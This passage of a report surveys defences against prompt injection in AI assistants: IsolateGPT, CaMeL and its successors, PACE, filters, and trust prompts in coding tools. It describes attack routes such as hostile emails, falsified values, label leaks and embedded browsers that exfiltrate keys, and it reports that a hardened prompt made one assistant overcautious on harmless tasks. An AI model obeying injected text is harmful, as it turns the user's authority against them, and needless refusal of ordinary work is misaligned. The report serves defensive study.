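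Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with a version of the same assistant without isolation. IsolateGPT blocked the attacks they tried and completed the same tasks as the other version on a set of LangChain benchmarks. Isolation increased running time by less than 30% for 75.73% of requests. This excludes the time users spend on approvals, and a single exchange between two plugins can involve three approvals unless the user has saved a permission.

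IsolateGPT doesn't try to stop an attack within one plugin. A stranger's email could still mislead the mail spoke, which can send mail by itself, although IsolateGPT prompts the user before any irreversible step. Messages that contain free text are another weak point. The hub can automatically check that a date field contains a date, but it can't detect whether a paragraph contains instructions, so the user has to check. In the developer's case, the stranger's instructions could reach the repository plugin only inside a message she had approved.

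### CaMeL fixes the plan before the model reads the mail

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, protects against attacks inside a single plugin too. It develops an idea that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans the task and a different model reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how the parts fit together. For the developer's request, the process would look like this:

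1. The planning model sees only her request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program: search the mail for the failing build, extract the name of the broken file, fetch that file, run the tests, report the result.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs this program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs something from an email, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. This model returns a value, such as a file name.
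4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. New values inherit the labels of the values that went into them.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the host's rules and allows or refuses the call.

The planning model never reads the stranger's email, so the email can't add a step to the program. It can still falsify a value. If the program had to send a reply to an address taken from the email, for instance, the stranger could supply their own address, and the labels are there to catch this. In CaMeL, a rule is a small Python function. The one below shows the idea (it is an illustration, not CaMeL's code):

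```python
def may_send_mail(recipient, body):
    if recipient.sources != {"user"}:
        return False, "the address did not come from the user"
    if recipient.value not in body.readers:
        return False, "this person may not read the text"
    return True, "allowed"
```

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on five models released between 2025 and 2026. The team, which included one of CaMeL's designers, divided the tools of AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, among several assistants directed by a central one, and ran 949 attacks on each model. CaMeL reduced the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, or about nine of 4,745 attacks.

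| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If the email shows that the build failed because of a second repository, an ordinary assistant can look there, but CaMeL can only follow the branches already in its program. Someone also has to document the form of each tool's results for every plugin, because the planning model needs to know it in advance.

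The two strongest models gained the least from CaMeL in this test, because hardly any attacks worked on them without it. CaMeL may still be useful for them, since Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark.

The remaining attacks all succeeded because, when one assistant passes work to another, the second treats the whole message as its user's instructions, including any part that came from a stranger. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data through separate channels and has the interpreter enforce the separation. No attack succeeded against it. It lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

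The experiments used no rules about data, so they measured only whether attackers could change the plan. They don't show how well the labels stop a falsified address, or how many legitimate calls such rules would block. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's labels can miss that a value depends on untrusted data when the data affects it only by determining which of two branches the program takes. CaMeL also checks only tool calls and doesn't check what a program does once a tool has started it, so it would let the assistant run a hostile test that was already in the developer's repository.

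Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the complete program before any tool runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, can enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring a security team's approval before a computer is isolated. If the program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns the offending sequence to the planning model so the model can revise the program. With CaMeL alone, an assistant might work through a long analysis before the rule stopped it at the last step. Because CaMeLoT has to simplify loops, it may reject some safe programs.

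FIDES, another system in this family, labels data for secrecy and trustworthiness while the assistant runs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, explains their common idea that a call can be unsafe because of what influenced it, even if its content doesn't look suspicious.

### PACE checks each call just before it runs

PACE, published in October 2026, is a different kind of successor to CaMeL. It lets the model plan freely and react to what it reads, then stops each tool call at the last moment:

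1. PACE freezes the call's arguments so that nothing can change them during the check.
2. It works out the call's effects from a description of the tool, for example that the call sends certain text to a certain address.
3. It checks whether the user's own request authorises those effects. Text that the model wrote or read can't extend this authority.
4. It traces where the arguments came from and looks for a path from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect.
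5. It allows, restricts or blocks the call, and records the outcome for later checks.

Li and colleagues compared PACE with earlier defences on eight benchmarks and three models, but did not test multi-CaMeL. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. The table shows their AgentDojo results. Each cell lists the success rate of the most successful group of attacks, then the share of ordinary tasks completed. DataSentinel is a filter that tries to detect injected instructions.

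| Defence | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% / 62.6% | 99.8% / 75.7% | 100% / 73.8% |
| DataSentinel | 35.3% / 73.8% | 78.1% / 85.0% | 84.1% / 83.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.3% / 35.1% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 36.1% / 57.0% |
| PACE | 0.0% / 59.7% | 5.1% / 75.3% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

CaMeL does far worse here than in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, partly because this table shows the worst group of attacks instead of an average. The models and attacks also differ. Li and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves, and researchers presenting a new defence have little reason to tune an old one. The ranking is probably right for task success, because PACE doesn't force the model to plan blindly, but the size of CaMeL's security gap needs independent confirmation.

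PACE reduced task success by at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks. But in a more detailed test on 1,167 selected cases, success on one benchmark fell from 66.7% to 33.3%, so the reduction is much larger for some kinds of task. The protection PACE gave also varied. On one set of attacks against GPT-5.6-luna, it lowered the attack success rate only from 50.5% to 30.8%.

The paper also includes a mathematical guarantee, but only for a stricter version of PACE than the one in the experiments. The tested version can allow a call that the tracing step would block if the user's request authorises it. This lets many legitimate tasks succeed that would otherwise fail, but part of the proof no longer applies, so PACE's good results are evidence of its performance rather than a guarantee. Both versions also depend on accurate descriptions of what each tool does, so neither would stop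 a plugin that secretly sends a second message.

### Filters and hardened prompts

Filters and hardened prompts are popular because a company can add them without changing its plugins or its host. In the DataSentinel row above, which is typical, the filter didn't reduce task success, but on two of the three models most attacks in the worst group got past it.

A hardened prompt can leave most attacks working and still make the assistant much worse at harmless tasks. In *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026), researchers told an assistant to treat files changed by a skill as untrusted and to check their contents against the user's request before acting on them. Attack success fell from 84.3% to 59.1%. On harmless tasks, the assistant's work passed 56.3% of tests, down from 86.7%, a larger drop than CaMeL caused on average in a different set of tasks. The prompt had made the assistant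 more cautious about everything, including the files it needed. The hardened prompt that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian used on TicketOracle did better against direct attacks, so results depend heavily on the task.

Vendors also train their models to resist injected instructions, and the low success rates against Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 show that this helps. But Peters-Gill and colleagues note that when researchers adapt their attacks to the system they are targeting, some attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested.

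Google's *Chrome Security* describes how Chrome's assistant combines these methods. The assistant uses markings that steer the model towards the user's instructions and away from those on a web page, training on known attacks, and a separate Gemini model that vets each action before it reaches the browser. The vetting step borrows from CaMeL's separation of roles, but uses a model to decide, whereas CaMeL uses ordinary code. A model can adapt to tasks that nobody wrote rules for, but it can also make mistakes.

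A filter or a trained model is therefore worth having in front of the stronger controls, because it reduces the number of attacks they have to stop and may alert the vendor to an attempt. But a company shouldn't give an assistant any access that it would refuse if there were no filter.

### The dispute over trust prompts

Many products leave the final decision to the user. In October 2026, Forever Security, the company behind BragJack, published research on how much protection this gives in coding assistants. The company studied the small browsers built into these products, which let the assistant preview a project or read a web page. Vendors had relaxed some of the usual browser rules to allow this. The company calls the problem EMBRACE, short for an embedded browser trusted like a real one. The findings and fixes below come from Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built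 into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*.

| Product | What the researchers reported | Response by October 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A web page could run an attacker's command after one keypress | Fixed on October 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | A web page could display a false address | Fixed on October 13 |
| Claude Desktop | A file in a project could read the rest of the disk | Anthropic declined the report; not among the flaws still open |
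| VS Code | A file in a project could read the rest of the disk | Microsoft declined the report; no fix |
| Codex | A file in a project could read the rest of the disk | No reply from OpenAI; no fix |

The file attack needs a developer to open a hostile project and click a link that the assistant offers. On the researchers' own machine, it collected login keys and access tokens and sent them out. The attack on Cursor didn't work every time, because it depended on the model's behaviour.

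Anthropic and Microsoft turned down the reports because of Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project folder. In their view, someone who accepts the prompt has already decided that the project's files are safe. This argument has some merit, because developers routinely run a project's tests and installation scripts, and a hostile project could use those to steal the same keys.

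Gal Weizman of Forever Security replied that a project nobody has trusted is unusable in these products, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'", and concludes that the prompt gives users no protection. He may overstate this, since Help Net Security quotes no figures on how often people accept, and a developer might occasionally hesitate over a stranger's project. But his main point is sound, because the prompt appears before the user knows what the project will do, offers only full trust or none, and makes it hard to work on the project without accepting. It also covers more than most people would expect. A developer who trusts a project enough to work on it hasn't obviously agreed to let a page inside it read her files elsewhere.

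Anthropic declined Forever Security's report of July 23 but accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day, which was inconsistent if both reports concerned the same flaw. The better repair is to restore the browser's rule that a local page can't read other files. This would protect people who click "Trust" without thinking, with very little downside for other users. In the meantime, Weizman recommends that teams using Codex or VS Code review the list of trusted projects on each machine and check the web pages in them.

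Approval works better for a single action with a clear effect, such as "send this text to this address". The approval box has to be somewhere the attacker can't click, unlike the one in Claude Dispatch. It also has to appear rarely enough that people read it, which creates a trade-off. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a system that asks a person only about severe actions. A higher threshold saved work, but the rate of severe harmful actions then rose from 1.7% to 7.7% when the tracking of untrusted data failed. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore assume that the automatic checks will sometimes miss something.

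### Protecting the developer's task

An attack on the developer's original task could pass through the five stages described earlier, starting when a stranger's text enters the context and ending when the attacker runs code or gains lasting control. The table shows which stage each defence stops or limits and who could implement that defence.

| Defence | Who can apply it | Stage it stops or limits | What she gives up |
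|---|---|---|---|
| Search only mail from the company's build system | Employer or plugin author | The attacker's text enters the context | Questions about other mail |
| Separate conversation for outside mail | User or host vendor | The assistant reads private data | Some convenience, because she copies text by hand |
| Outbound traffic only to approved addresses | Employer | The data leaves | Free choice of packages and websites |
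| Read-only access to mail and code | User, employer or plugin author | The assistant acts with her authority | Replies and repairs by the assistant |

| A fixed plan (CaMeL) or a check on each call (PACE) | Host vendor | The assistant acts with her authority | Some tasks fail |
| A tool that only runs tests | Plugin author | Code runs, or the attacker's control persists | Other commands through the assistant |
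| Tests on an isolated machine without her keys | Employer or host vendor | Code runs, or the attacker's control persists | Time to set up the machine |
| Approval for each new memory | Host vendor | Code runs, or the attacker's control persists | An extra click |

For this task, read-only access is the strong protection with the fewest drawbacks. If the tool could only run tests, and ran them on an isolated machine, the stranger's email could do little more than mislead her about why the build failed.

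If the developer then asks the assistant to repair the fault, read-only access is no longer enough. The assistant could propose its change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the company uses it. The test server that runs the proposed code then needs isolation too, and should hold no valuable keys. The developer controls none of this, and she can't install CaMeL or PACE in a product she rents from a vendor.

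The protocol's maintainers can make safe choices easier for everyone else. They already require each token to name the server it is for, so a stolen token won't work on another server. They could also require plugins to declare the format of their results, a declaration CaMeL depends on, and adopt the warning label that OX Security proposed for STDIO commands. But a plugin that ignores these rules will still connect to many hosts, so host vendors have to enforce them. Employers have the most influence before a plugin is installed, when they can still decide not to connect the mailbox.
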